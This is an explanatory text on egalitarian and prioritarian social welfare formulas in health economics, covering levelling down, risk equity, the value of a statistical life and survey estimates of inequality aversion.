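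Few egalitarians care about equality alone. Parfit's moderate egalitarians hold that when some people gain and nobody loses, the gains always outweigh any added inequality. They would rather have half the population at 100 and half at 200 than everyone at 100, but they might still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. Strong egalitarians think levelling down can sometimes be better overall. In a later article, Parfit (2012) argues that moderation is not enough to escape the levelling-down objection, since a theory can imply acceptable verdicts overall and still be implausible about what makes outcomes better or worse.

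The rank-weighted sum is moderate in this sense. For two people, with a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off and 1/4 on the better-off, it equals the mean minus a quarter of the gap, so lifespans of 80 and 60 score 70 − 5 = 65. Cutting the 80 to 60 removes the penalty of 5 but lowers the mean by 10, so the score drops to 60. If the penalty were the whole gap, the original distribution would score 70 − 20 = 50, and levelling down would raise the score to 60. Any penalty above half the gap has this effect, because it gives the better-off person's years a negative weight. This mistake is easy to make because subtracting a measure of inequality from a total is an obvious way to write fairness into a model.

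In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, an implication that others find incredible. His reason is that it is unfair for some people to be blind through no fault of their own while others can see. He still thinks the first world is much worse overall, and he would not blind anybody. Pursuing only freedom or only total happiness would also have terrible results, but we don't conclude that they are worthless.

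Temkin traces the objection's appeal to the principle that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone. Justice seems to be a counterexample. It seems bad if murderers end up with better lives than saints, even if neither group would have been better off in a fairer world. Temkin also presses the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians themselves break with the spirit of this principle. They say the outcome is better if a poor person gets a benefit than if a rich person gets an equal one, although the total gain is the same.

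These replies weaken the general principle. But someone could accept that it is bad for murderers to flourish and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Temkin regards that position as little more than an insistent denial. He may be right, although the egalitarian's confidence that the unfairness counts for something seems to rest just as much on intuition.

For a modeller, the practical difference is separability, economists' term for the condition that a ranking should not depend on people the decision doesn't affect. Prioritarian formulas satisfy it and rank-weighted sums don't. Suppose the choice is between lifespans of (80, 60) and (70, 64), and a third person's lifespan is the same either way. The Gini weights for three people are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

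| Third person's lifespan | Score with (80, 60) | Score with (70, 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| 90 | 70.0 | 68.9 |

Under rank weights, which of two options is better can depend on the lifespan of a third person whom the decision doesn't affect. Under Atkinson's formula, that person adds the same amount to both scores, so their lifespan doesn't change the comparison. An egalitarian can reply that fairness is about how people fare relative to others. But then the modeller has to decide which others count. Parfit thinks that if inequality is bad in itself, the natural answer is everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants. A health service that used rank weights would have to choose a smaller group, and its choice could affect which treatments it bought.

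### Comparing people and measuring well-being

Healthy lifespans suit these formulas because a year is the same length for everyone and zero has a clear meaning. Well-being is harder to use in them, and each formula requires different information about it.

| Formula | What we must be able to compare between people | A change to the figures that never alters the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sizes of gains and losses | Adding 10 to one person's figures |
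| Product | Nothing, but each person needs a meaningful zero | Doubling one person's figures |
| Atkinson, with ε above 0 and not 1 | Levels, and the ratios between them | Doubling everyone's figures |
| Rank-weighted sum | Levels, and sizes of gains and losses | Adding 10 to everyone's figures |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels only | Squaring everyone's figures, if none is negative |

*A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) cites earlier proofs that leximin and the sum are distinguished by the comparisons between people they require. The sum needs comparisons of units, while leximin needs comparisons of levels. A planner who can tell who is worse off, but not by how much, can therefore use leximin but not the sum. The priority view needs more than either because, as Parfit points out, each extra unit must be an equal benefit at every level, so that going from 99 to 100 helps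 a person as much as going from 9 to 10. Otherwise we can't ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

Atkinson's formula also needs a meaningful zero, and *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) shows that this causes serious problems. If zero is the point at which a life stops being worth living, some lives may fall below it. QALY scales also allow for states worse than death. With ε = 3, making people below zero even worse off would raise the formula's value. With many other values of ε, the formula is undefined for them.

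If we set zero at the worst level on offer to avoid negative figures, adding an option nobody would choose can change how Atkinson's formula ranks the others. Nebel imagines two equally miserable people. We can benefit both by 1 unit or one of them by 3, which gives (1, 1) or (0, 3). With ε = 0.5, helping both is better. Adding a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off moves the zero, so the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping only one is now better under the formula. Nebel concludes that we should reject Atkinson's formula. This is a strong argument against using it for well-being as a whole, but a much weaker one against using it for lifespans, which can't be negative.

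The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a prioritarian formula that avoids the problem:

$$W=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\alpha h_i}$$

The α in Kolm's formula corresponds to the ε in Atkinson's. Kolm's formula works for negative figures, and adding the same amount to everyone's level doesn't affect the ranking. It depends on the differences between people's levels rather than the ratios. Temkin notes that many people think levels of 2,000 and 1,000 are more unequal than 20 and 10. Kolm's formula fits that judgement better than Atkinson's, which treats the two cases as equally unequal. For the two lifespans, the break-even α is about 0.02.

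The usual complaint about Kolm's formula is that switching from years to months could reverse its ranking. Among prioritarian formulas, only Atkinson's family avoids this problem, which is why the legal scholar Matthew Adler favours it. Nebel answers that well-being levels are quantities with units, like lengths, rather than bare numbers. On that approach, α is 0.02 *per year*, or about 0.0017 per month, and converting α along with the lifespans preserves the ranking.

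In the study of reminder letters, the targeted letter came out best under Kolm's formula when α was above about 0.12, and under Atkinson's when ε was above about 8. Survey estimates for the English public are above both thresholds, so the two formulas lead to the same choice in this case.

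## Fair chances or fair outcomes

The formulas for healthy lifespans assumed that the health service knew exactly what each programme would do, but usually it knows only the odds. A modeller then has to average over possible outcomes as well as combine different people's well-being, and can do either first. An ex ante method calculates each person's expected well-being, then applies the fairness formula to those expectations. An ex post method applies the formula to people's well-being in each possible outcome, then takes the expected value of the results. A plain sum gives the same answer either way, but a formula that favours equality may give different answers.

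### Three lotteries for two people

*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares three lotteries for Ann and Bob, who can each win a prize worth 1. The scores below are equally distributed equivalents under Atkinson's formula with ε = 0.5, calculated by averaging the square roots and squaring the result.

| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
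|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin picks the winner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both win or both lose | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a coin picks the winner, Ann and Bob each expect 0.5, so the ex ante score is 0.5. But however the coin lands, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the ex post score is 0.25. The ex ante method scores this lottery differently from the one Ann always wins, but the same as the one in which both win or both lose, because each person has a half chance of winning in both. The ex post method scores the coin the same as Ann's certain win, but differently from the shared result. Fleurbaey thinks most people would rank the shared result first, the coin second and Ann's certain win last, and neither method gives that ranking.

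The ex post score also depends on whether the modeller converts the sum of the square roots to an equivalent before averaging, a step that made no difference when there was no risk. Without this conversion, all three lotteries tie with a score of 1. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, show that they tie for any concave function. A modeller who wants the formula to favour shared results therefore has to convert the score for heads and the score for tails separately before averaging them.

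Fleurbaey defends the ex post view that tossing a coin between Ann and Bob is no better than letting Ann win for certain. The argument uses a device that already has the winner's name printed on it. An impartial planner who can read the name shouldn't care whether it is Ann's or Bob's, and being unable to read it shouldn't change that. A coin in the air is much the same, since its speed and spin already determine how it will land. Fleurbaey agrees that something is wrong if Ann wins because she is the niece of the king's butler, and so stipulates that an earlier coin toss selected her.

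That addition is a large concession. If an earlier toss selected Ann, Bob has had a fair chance, and Diamond could readily accept the tie. Diamond objected to the case in which Bob never had a chance.

### Keeney's result

Safety regulators often look only at the number of deaths. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that, if people's risks are independent, no utility function of that number can favour both equal risks and avoiding catastrophes.

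Suppose one policy exposes Ann and Bob each to a 0.1 risk of death, and another exposes Ann to a 0.2 risk and Bob to none. Expected deaths are 0.2 under both policies.

| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Difference | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Write u(d) for the score when d people die. The equal policy's expected score exceeds the unequal one's by

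$$0.01\,[\,u(0)-2u(1)+u(2)\,]$$

This is positive only if u(0) − u(1) is larger than u(1) − u(2), so the first death must lower the score by more than the second does. A function with this shape is convex. The same holds for any two independent risks p₁ and p₂ that add up to s, because the expected score is

$$(1-s)\,u(0)+s\,u(1)+p_1p_2\,[\,u(0)-2u(1)+u(2)\,]$$

Only the last term depends on how the two people share the total risk, and for a fixed total the product p₁p₂ is largest when the risks are equal.

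Someone averse to catastrophe prefers one certain death to an even chance of two deaths or none. For this person, u(1) must be greater than the average of u(0) and u(2), which makes the bracket negative. The two attitudes therefore require utility functions that curve in opposite directions.

Equalising people's risks can conflict with avoiding disasters, but the conflict is often tiny. If 1,000 people each face an independent risk of death of 0.001, the variance of the number of deaths is 0.999. If 500 of them face a risk of 0.002 and the rest face none, it is 0.998. A regulator dealing with small, independent risks could therefore equalise them and hardly change the chance of a disaster.

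*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) explains how the conflict between equalising risks and avoiding multiple deaths depends on the way the risks are connected. If a single explosion would kill both Ann and Bob, equal risks of 0.1 mean a 0.1 chance of two deaths, compared with 0.01 if the risks were independent. If the hazard can kill either of them but never both, equal risks mean a 0.2 chance of one death, the same as when Ann bears the whole risk, so the conflict disappears. For two people, equalising the risks always makes the number of deaths more spread out unless it also makes the risks less correlated.

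Keeney's function also favours equality only because equal independent risks produce a wider spread in the number of deaths, which the function rewards. Like any function that counts only lives, it gives the same value to a fair draw and an official's arbitrary choice if the same number of people die. A modeller who cares about equal risks has to record each person's risk as well as the number of deaths. Keeney and Robert Winkler did this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which combines fairness in the process, fairness in the results and loss of life in one utility model. With separate terms, a planner can value both equal risks and fewer catastrophes, and only has to decide which matters more when they conflict.

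### Whether people are averse to catastrophe

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with independent risks to everyone that add up to one expected death. In a group of 100, each person's risk is 1 in 100, which gives a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents accepted the certain death, which suggests that they were averse to catastrophe.

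The result has not replicated well. When the decision researchers Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. In a 1995 survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Most later studies found the same tendency, although 22 senior French officials were strongly averse to catastrophe. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the 1982 question presented the certain death as a sacrifice that would save the other 99.

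The question doesn't test whether people want equal risks, either. If nobody knows who the victim will be, each person may face a 1% risk under both options.

Another of Keller and Sarin's questions does test it. A hundred islanders need a serum. There is enough to give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or to give the 50 northerners a double dose and the 50 southerners none, leaving them with risks of 5% and 15% respectively. Ten people are expected to die either way. Of the 53 respondents, 52 chose equal doses, although this slightly raises the variance in the number of deaths, from 8.75 to 9. It seems unlikely that they wanted a higher variance. They probably objected to leaving the southerners without serum, which a utility function that depends only on the number of deaths can't reflect.

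### A hurricane and a lifeboat

*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes two cases that separate these concerns completely. In one, a hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with 50 residents, and is equally likely to strike either. Say the chance of a hurricane is 20%. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, which makes that city safe and leaves the other with a 10% risk, or split the budget, which leaves each with a 5% risk. Either way, there is a 10% chance that 50 people die. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths must be indifferent, and so must one who applies an impartial ex post formula, but an ex ante formula favours splitting the budget.

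In the other case, a boat with four passengers is sinking, and the lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die, or let all four board, with an even chance that all four live or all four die. Each passenger has a half chance of survival under both plans, so an ex ante formula scores them equally. An ex post formula that penalises inequality favours letting everyone board, while a penalty for catastrophe favours drawing lots.

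It isn't obvious which is right. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft has a hidden defect. Each has a one in four chance of dying however they travel, but if each takes a different aircraft, one is sure to die and the other three will grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together. Yet the US President and Vice President fly separately, and that seems sensible too.

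Fleurbaey doubts that deaths are worse in themselves when many happen at once. A one in n chance that n people each gain 10 dollars seems fairer than a certain 10 dollars for one of them, and the same should hold for losing 10 dollars and for death, which is just a much larger loss. Fleurbaey allows exceptions, such as a disaster that kills so many people that a whole line of future generations never exists. The flying examples fit this view, since flying separately protects the government and flying together prevents bereavement. A modeller could score those effects directly instead of changing the curvature of the utility function for every death.

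Knowing each person's risk and the odds of each number of deaths may not be enough to judge how fair a plan is. In a third case from Gajdos and colleagues, a skipper has two plans for saving five passengers. Each passenger's risk of death is the same under both plans, and so are the odds that none, one or three will die. But under one plan a single passenger has a 25% chance of dying alone, while under the other two passengers each have a 12.5% chance of dying alone. Anyone who thinks it is worse to die alone might care how that risk is divided among the passengers. Peter Fishburn and Philip Straffin's *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) identifies a related concern called dispersive equity, which can mean spreading deaths across families or neighbourhoods instead of concentrating them in a few.

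### The value of a statistical life

Most safety regulators use cost-benefit analysis instead of these formulas. It adds up gains and losses in money, so it needs a price for reducing risk. The value of a statistical life is the amount someone would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If someone would pay 80 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is 8 million dollars, about the figure that Rheinberger and Treich give for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

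Adler and colleagues derive the value for a person with wealth c and a probability p of surviving:

$$\text{VSL}=\frac{u(c)-v(c)}{p\,u'(c)+(1-p)\,v'(c)}$$

Here u(c) is the person's well-being if they live, v(c) is the value to them of leaving c behind if they die, and u′ and v′ are the value of an extra dollar in each case. The top of the fraction is what survival adds, and the bottom is the expected value of a dollar. If u is the square root of wealth and bequests are worth nothing to the person, the fraction simplifies to 2c/p. Doubling someone's wealth or halving their chance of survival, p, then doubles the value of reducing their risk.

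Cost-benefit analysis therefore favours people in great danger. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, argues that this happens because money is nearly worthless to someone who will probably die, not because the method accounts for fairness. Such a person will pay almost anything for a better chance of survival, so the amount they would pay is a poor measure of how much good that chance would do. Linnerooth accepts willingness to pay as a guide only when risks are small.

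In practice, agencies mostly avoid the issue by using one average value of life for everybody. American regulators refused to use a higher value for airline passengers, who are richer than average, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety themselves. With a single value, the benefit side of the analysis is the expected number of lives saved multiplied by a constant.

Adler and colleagues compare cost-benefit analysis that uses individual values with five social welfare functions. In the table, u is a person's well-being, g is a concave function, h is an increasing function applied to the total, and E is expected value.

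| Method | Score | Is reducing a richer person's risk worth more? | Is reducing risk worth more for someone in greater danger? | Is it averse to catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Sum of gains in money | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | E[Σu] | Yes | No | No |
| Transformed utilitarian | E[h(Σu)] | Yes | If h is convex | If h is concave |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Σg(E[u]) | Depends on the curves | Yes | No |
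| Ex post prioritarian | E[Σg(u)] | Depends on the curves; yes if bequests are worth nothing | No | No |
| Transformed ex post prioritarian | E[h(Σg(u))] | As in the row above | If h is convex | If h is concave |

The answers about danger assume independent risks for the two transformed methods.

The utilitarian rule favours the rich because, in this model, they have more well-being to lose. Ex ante prioritarianism can cancel that out. If g is the logarithm and bequests are worth nothing, the value of a small reduction in risk is 1/p, whatever the person's wealth.

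The formula also favours rescue over prevention. Suppose twelve trapped miners each have a 50% chance of survival, and a rescue would make them all safe. The rescue would save six lives on average and add 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, to the score. A road safety programme that saves eight lives on average, among people who are almost certain to survive anyway, adds only about 8. Many people also prefer rescue, as Schelling observed in 1968. But choosing the rescue saves two fewer lives on average, and the people whom the road programme would have saved lose as much as the miners would.

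The transformed methods face Keeney's conflict again, since h can't be both convex and concave. They also make the value of saving one person depend on what happens to others. Adler and colleagues imagine three equally wealthy people, Joe, Jane and Sally, and a 25% chance of an event that would kill Joe unless a policy saves him. If h is the logarithm, and well-being is 10 for the living and 5 for the dead, saving Joe adds 0.072 to the score when the event would also kill Jane and Sally, and 0.046 when it wouldn't. Saving him therefore adds 58% more to the score in the wider disaster, although his own loss would be the same in both cases.

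Fleurbaey's expected equivalent is one of these transformed methods, with a convex h, so it can have the same problem in reverse. A planner might at least want to leave people who are already dead out of the calculation. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that only the utilitarian version of the expected equivalent and a special multiplicative version meet this requirement. The multiplicative version allows any degree of inequality aversion but restricts the range of well-being levels.

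### When everyone prefers the option that is sure to turn out worse

In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) question that reasoning in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Although screening had a slightly negative expected value for each woman, it would have greatly helped those with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

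The Task Force was following ex ante Pareto, Harsanyi's premise that an option is better if it is better for everyone in expectation. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve test it on a simpler case. Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both children with considerably impaired sight and a well-being of 0.8. The second would give one child perfect sight and a well-being of 1, and leave the other with severely impaired sight and a well-being of 0.65, with equal chances for each child. The second medicine gives each child an expected well-being of 0.825, so it is better according to ex ante Pareto.

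Suppose, though, that Teresa cares enough about the worse off to prefer levels of (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0.65). Atkinson's formula with ε = 2 fits this preference, since it gives the unequal pair an equivalent of 0.788. She doesn't know which child will be unlucky, but she knows that one will be, so she knows the risky medicine will lead to an outcome she considers worse. An ex ante formula still ranks the risky medicine higher, with a score of 0.825.

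Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this is irrational because it violates a form of state dominance: Teresa would reject the risky medicine if she had full information, whatever that information was. They imagine that each child has a guardian. Both guardians would ask for the risky medicine if they knew only the odds, but one would object if they knew everything. Teresa can take that objection into account without knowing which guardian would make it.

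The argument doesn't apply if Adam is the only patient, or if the children are sure to have the same outcome, because full information might then favour either medicine. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) defends the expected equivalent partly because it respects this distinction. It works like an ex post rule when we know the final distribution in advance, and like an ex ante rule when the risk creates no inequality.

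Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow Teresa to include fair chances in the description of the outcome, as Broome does. On the figures above, she should choose the risky medicine if she thinks the fair chance adds more than 0.012 to the value of the unequal outcome, so even a mild concern for fair chances could change her choice.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give two reasons why Teresa could still refuse if Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the risky medicine. First, the patients' wishes rest on incomplete information. Second, autonomy covers only choices that people have a right to make, and the medicine is hers. The first reason seems weak, because nobody has the missing facts and people make nearly all their important decisions without complete information. The second works for a stranger, but less well for a health service that its patients pay for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept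 that a doctor acting as a woman's agent shouldn't advise her to have a test that is a bad bet for her. They suggest that the Task Force could instead consider spending money on reducing false alarms, so that screening became worthwhile for each woman, even if this took slightly more from other services than she gained.

Judging each decision separately also creates a problem. Suppose a health service faces a hundred independent choices like Teresa's, each affecting everyone, and the effects add up over people's lives. Always choosing the safe option gives each person a total of 80. Always choosing the risky one gives an average of 82.5, and about 93% of people end up above 80. With ε = 2, a planner who looked at the final totals would prefer the risky policy, even though the same planner would reject the risky option in each decision taken alone. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over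 many small gambles, but not when a child can lose most of their sight in a single one. The ex post argument is therefore strongest for large, one-off harms such as an early death from cancer.

Fleurbaey proved that if we treat people impartially and follow what we would prefer with full information, we cannot keep both ex ante Pareto and even a minimal preference for equality. Harsanyi would give up the preference for equality, while Fleurbaey gives up ex ante Pareto.

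### Combining the two methods

One compromise is to average the ex ante and ex post scores, as the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggested in 1997. With equal weights, the three lotteries at the start of this section score 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, which ranks them in the order Fleurbaey thinks most people would choose.

Averaging doesn't remove the conflict, however. If the ex ante score has more than about a third of the weight, Teresa must choose the risky medicine, whose outcome she is sure to consider worse. If it has less, she must choose the medicine that is worse for both children in expectation. Someone who regards Pareto or full information as a strict requirement of rationality can't accept this formula. It makes more sense to someone who thinks people's prospects and their final conditions both give us reasons, and that either can outweigh the other.

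In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, Bovens (2014) takes that view and distinguishes four things a planner might care about. The table lists the lotteries and a fourth option that gives Ann and Bob 0.5 each for certain.

| Option | Equal outcomes | No risk for either person | No risk for the group's total | Equal expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
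| A coin picks the winner | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both win or both lose | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ann always wins | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Aversion to catastrophe concerns the group's total, and it favours the coin over the shared result. If the prize is survival, the ranking that Fleurbaey finds intuitive therefore conflicts with that aversion.

Bovens gives each concern its own strength. The two concerns about outcomes, equality and the group's total, go into an ex post score, and the two about people's prospects go into an ex ante score. The final score is a weighted average of these two scores. Bovens would set the weights by the relative strength of the concerns, so a planner who cares mostly about outcomes would give most weight to the ex post score.

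The column about risk for each person is the hardest to justify, because the well-being figures already reflect how Ann and Bob feel about risk. Bovens replies that planners may be more cautious for other people than those people would be for themselves, since it is harder to accept having gambled and lost on someone else's behalf. This caution is understandable, but patients who wanted the gamble might reasonably object to giving up a better prospect so that a planner can avoid guilt.

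Fleurbaey mentions that we can also give chances some weight by counting hope as part of a person's life. Someone who spends a year with an even chance of a kidney may have a better year than someone who knows they won't get one, even if neither receives it. An ex post formula applied to whole lives can then rank the coin toss above Ann's certain win. Counting hope also makes it better to hold the draw late, because the hope lasts longer. But this approach works only if people know about the draw, and some patients may find the waiting worse than an early refusal.

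Bovens's method can also run in reverse. A planner ranks several options, and a computer finds which strengths of the four concerns would produce that ranking. Often many combinations fit. If none do, the planner has to change the ranking. This happens, for instance, when the planner ranks one guaranteed outcome below another that is worse for everyone.

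## Setting how much fairness is worth

Health economists, like Bovens, infer values from choices, but they use the public's choices. They ask people to choose between programmes, then look for the value of ε, the inequality aversion in Atkinson's formula, that would lead a planner to make the same choices. Estimates of ε for health range from about 1.4 to 29, and much of that variation has little to do with how much people care about fairness.

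### Trading total health for a more equal distribution

The usual method is the benefit trade-off. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, used it with 1,101 Dutch adults in June 2025. Respondents choose between two programmes for two groups of equal size, which start with healthy life expectancies of 74 and 62 years. Programme A adds seven years for the healthier group and three for the less healthy one. Programme B adds three years for the healthier group and, at first, eight for the less healthy one. The researchers then lower the eight to two, one year at a time, and note when the respondent switches from B to A.

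Suppose someone still prefers B when it adds five years for the less healthy group, but prefers A when B adds only four. The researchers take the midpoint, 4.5, as the point where the programmes tie. A would leave the groups at 81 and 65 years, and B at 77 and 66.5, so

$$81^{1-\varepsilon}+65^{1-\varepsilon}=77^{1-\varepsilon}+66.5^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Both sides equal 2 when ε is 1, whatever the lifespans, so that solution is uninformative. The other solution is ε ≈ 5.36. With this value, an extra year for the less healthy group at the starting levels counts (74/62)^5.36 ≈ 2.6 times as much as one for the healthier group.

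| Gain to the less healthy group at which A and B tie | Total years given up | ε | Weight on the less healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Below 3 | More than 4 | None fits | None |

The median Dutch respondent gave the answer in the example. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) found a median of 10.95 among 244 people. That median is the next switching point down, only one question later, so the roughly doubled figure doesn't imply twice the concern for equality.

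In the last question, B adds three years for the healthier group and two for the other, so it is worse than A for both. Anyone who still picks B is levelling down, and no value of ε fits their answers.

### Other ways of asking

The figure of 3.5 that Premji, Walker and colleagues (2025) use for England in *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts* comes from an experiment with sliders. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, recruited 337 people in the UK and ran it in December 2021 and January 2022. Participants shared a budget among three imaginary people, some of whom got more health from each unit than others did. If p is how much health a person gets from one unit, the best split under Atkinson's formula satisfies

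$$\frac{h_1}{h_2}=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

If one person benefits twice as much per unit as another, an even split of the budget makes the first person twice as healthy as the second, which implies an ε of 1. Giving 62% of the budget to the second person leaves the first only 1.22 times as healthy, which implies an ε of 3.5. The researchers fitted ε to many such choices and allowed for mistakes. People who split everything evenly out of habit will also appear to have an ε of 1. The researchers tested a model in which participants cared only about how they shared the budget, and it fitted the choices much worse.

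The 3.5 is the median of the participants' individual estimates. When the researchers fitted a single ε to everyone's choices together, they got about 1.6, or 1.4 when participants didn't know the imaginary people's incomes. This difference was large enough to change the result of a simulated choice between two policies. The policy that produced more health ranked higher under the single estimate, while the more equal one ranked higher under the median and under 51% of participants' own estimates. Nearly a third of participants had an ε of 15 or more, which is close to maximin.

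Another method is to ask people to trade off numbers of patients. Kolasa and Lewandowski (2015), in *Does it matter whose opinion we seek*, asked 97 people in Poland how many less severely ill patients a health service would have to treat to make up for not treating ten severely ill ones, if every patient would gain the same amount. Some answers of this kind can be converted into a value for ε. Suppose someone judges that treating 20 patients at 0.8 of full health is as good as treating 10 at 0.4. If the gains are small, a gain counts twice as much for someone with half the health, so ε is 1. The severely ill patients in the Polish survey started at zero health, which makes the ratio between the two health levels undefined, so Kolasa and Lewandowski reported severity weights instead.

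The median student in that survey answered 20 patients when the less ill group started at 0.2 of full health, and 100 when it started at 0.8. The median respondent over 65 answered ten every time. Kolasa and Lewandowski call the older group egalitarian because they refused to rank patients by severity. Under a prioritarian formula, though, their answers give no priority to the worse off. Given a choice between four extra years for everyone and eight for the group with shorter lives, the median older respondent chose four for everyone.

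A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between packages that differ in several ways at once. Researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a package's appeal, then divide one effect by another to see how much of one feature people would give up for the other. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* (Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues, 2026) presented 614 Dutch adults with twelve pairs of health programmes. The programmes varied in total healthy years gained, the share going to the poorer half of patients, the rise in insurance premiums, and whether they prevented or cured disease.

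The distribution across income groups mattered most, with 40.5% of the total importance. But respondents preferred an even split to one that gave three quarters of the gains to the poor. A programme favouring the poor had to produce about 14,000 more healthy years among 10,000 patients to be as attractive as an even split. Respondents disliked a programme favouring the rich about four and a half times as much. If the poorer half starts in worse health, no single ε fits both results, because a positive ε would favour giving the poor more than half of the same total and a negative ε would favour giving the rich more than half.

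The last method puts people behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose between societies without knowing which position they will have. Suppose someone is indifferent between a society in which everyone rates their life at 4 out of 10 and one in which half the people are at 6 and half at 3. This implies that their ε is 2, because at that value the equally distributed equivalent of the second society is the harmonic mean of 6 and 3, which is 4.

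Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used this approach with 300 people matched to the UK population by age, sex and party support. They described five imaginary lives, from a fulfilling job and close family to isolation and ill health, so that everyone would use the 0–10 scale similarly. Participants then chose between certain and risky results, both for themselves and for society. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's choices instead of assuming Atkinson's formula. Most of the curves were concave, and people disliked inequality in society more than risk in their own lives, regardless of their politics. A modeller who set ε from people's caution about their own lives would therefore probably set it too low.

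### Why the estimates differ

Two American surveys adapted the English questionnaire. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues excluded people who had not understood the task, and found that 88% of the rest would give up some total health for equality (*Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*). Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) did not screen for understanding, and found that 66% would (*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*). Boujaoude, Dalziel and Cookson (2025) ran an Australian version (*Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality*).

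| Survey | Median ε | Weight on a gain to the poorest fifth, against 1 for the richest |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Robson and colleagues | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| United States, Shimamoto and colleagues | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| England, Robson and colleagues | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| United States, Slejko and colleagues | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| Australia, Boujaoude and colleagues | 27.16 | About 5 |

Australia has by far the highest ε, yet its weight on the poorest fifth is lower than England's. The weight depends on the health gap as well as on ε, so when respondents see a smaller gap, it takes a larger ε to produce the same weight. The English median ε of 10.95 and the American figure of 9.1 come from identical answers to the seven questions. They differ only because the American questionnaire gave starting points of 72 and 58 years instead of 74 and 62.

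A modeller therefore can't safely take ε from one survey and apply it to another measure of health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) shows that, with ε fixed at 10, the weight on the most deprived group in England ranges from 4.8 to 21.7, depending on how the modeller adjusts life expectancy for poor health.

Some of the spread probably comes from people who weren't paying attention. Only 440 of the 965 people in Shimamoto and colleagues' survey gave answers that fitted an expected pattern. Of those, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, so 65% of the usable answers could have come from people clicking the same button each time. Among the 104 people who took longest, the median ε was about 4.5, half the main figure. The Dutch survey provides more direct evidence, since 20% of the classifiable answers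 from people who failed the basic checks were all B, compared with 5% among those who passed every check.

A person can also choose B every time because they think a public programme should give everybody the same gain. They will dislike A, which gives seven years to one group and three to the other, and prefer B when it offers three years to each. The survey would classify them as an extreme egalitarian who is willing to level down, although they may have no view about final lifespans. This might explain why Dutch respondents from the same panel seemed strongly averse to inequality in one study and unwilling to favour the poor in the other.

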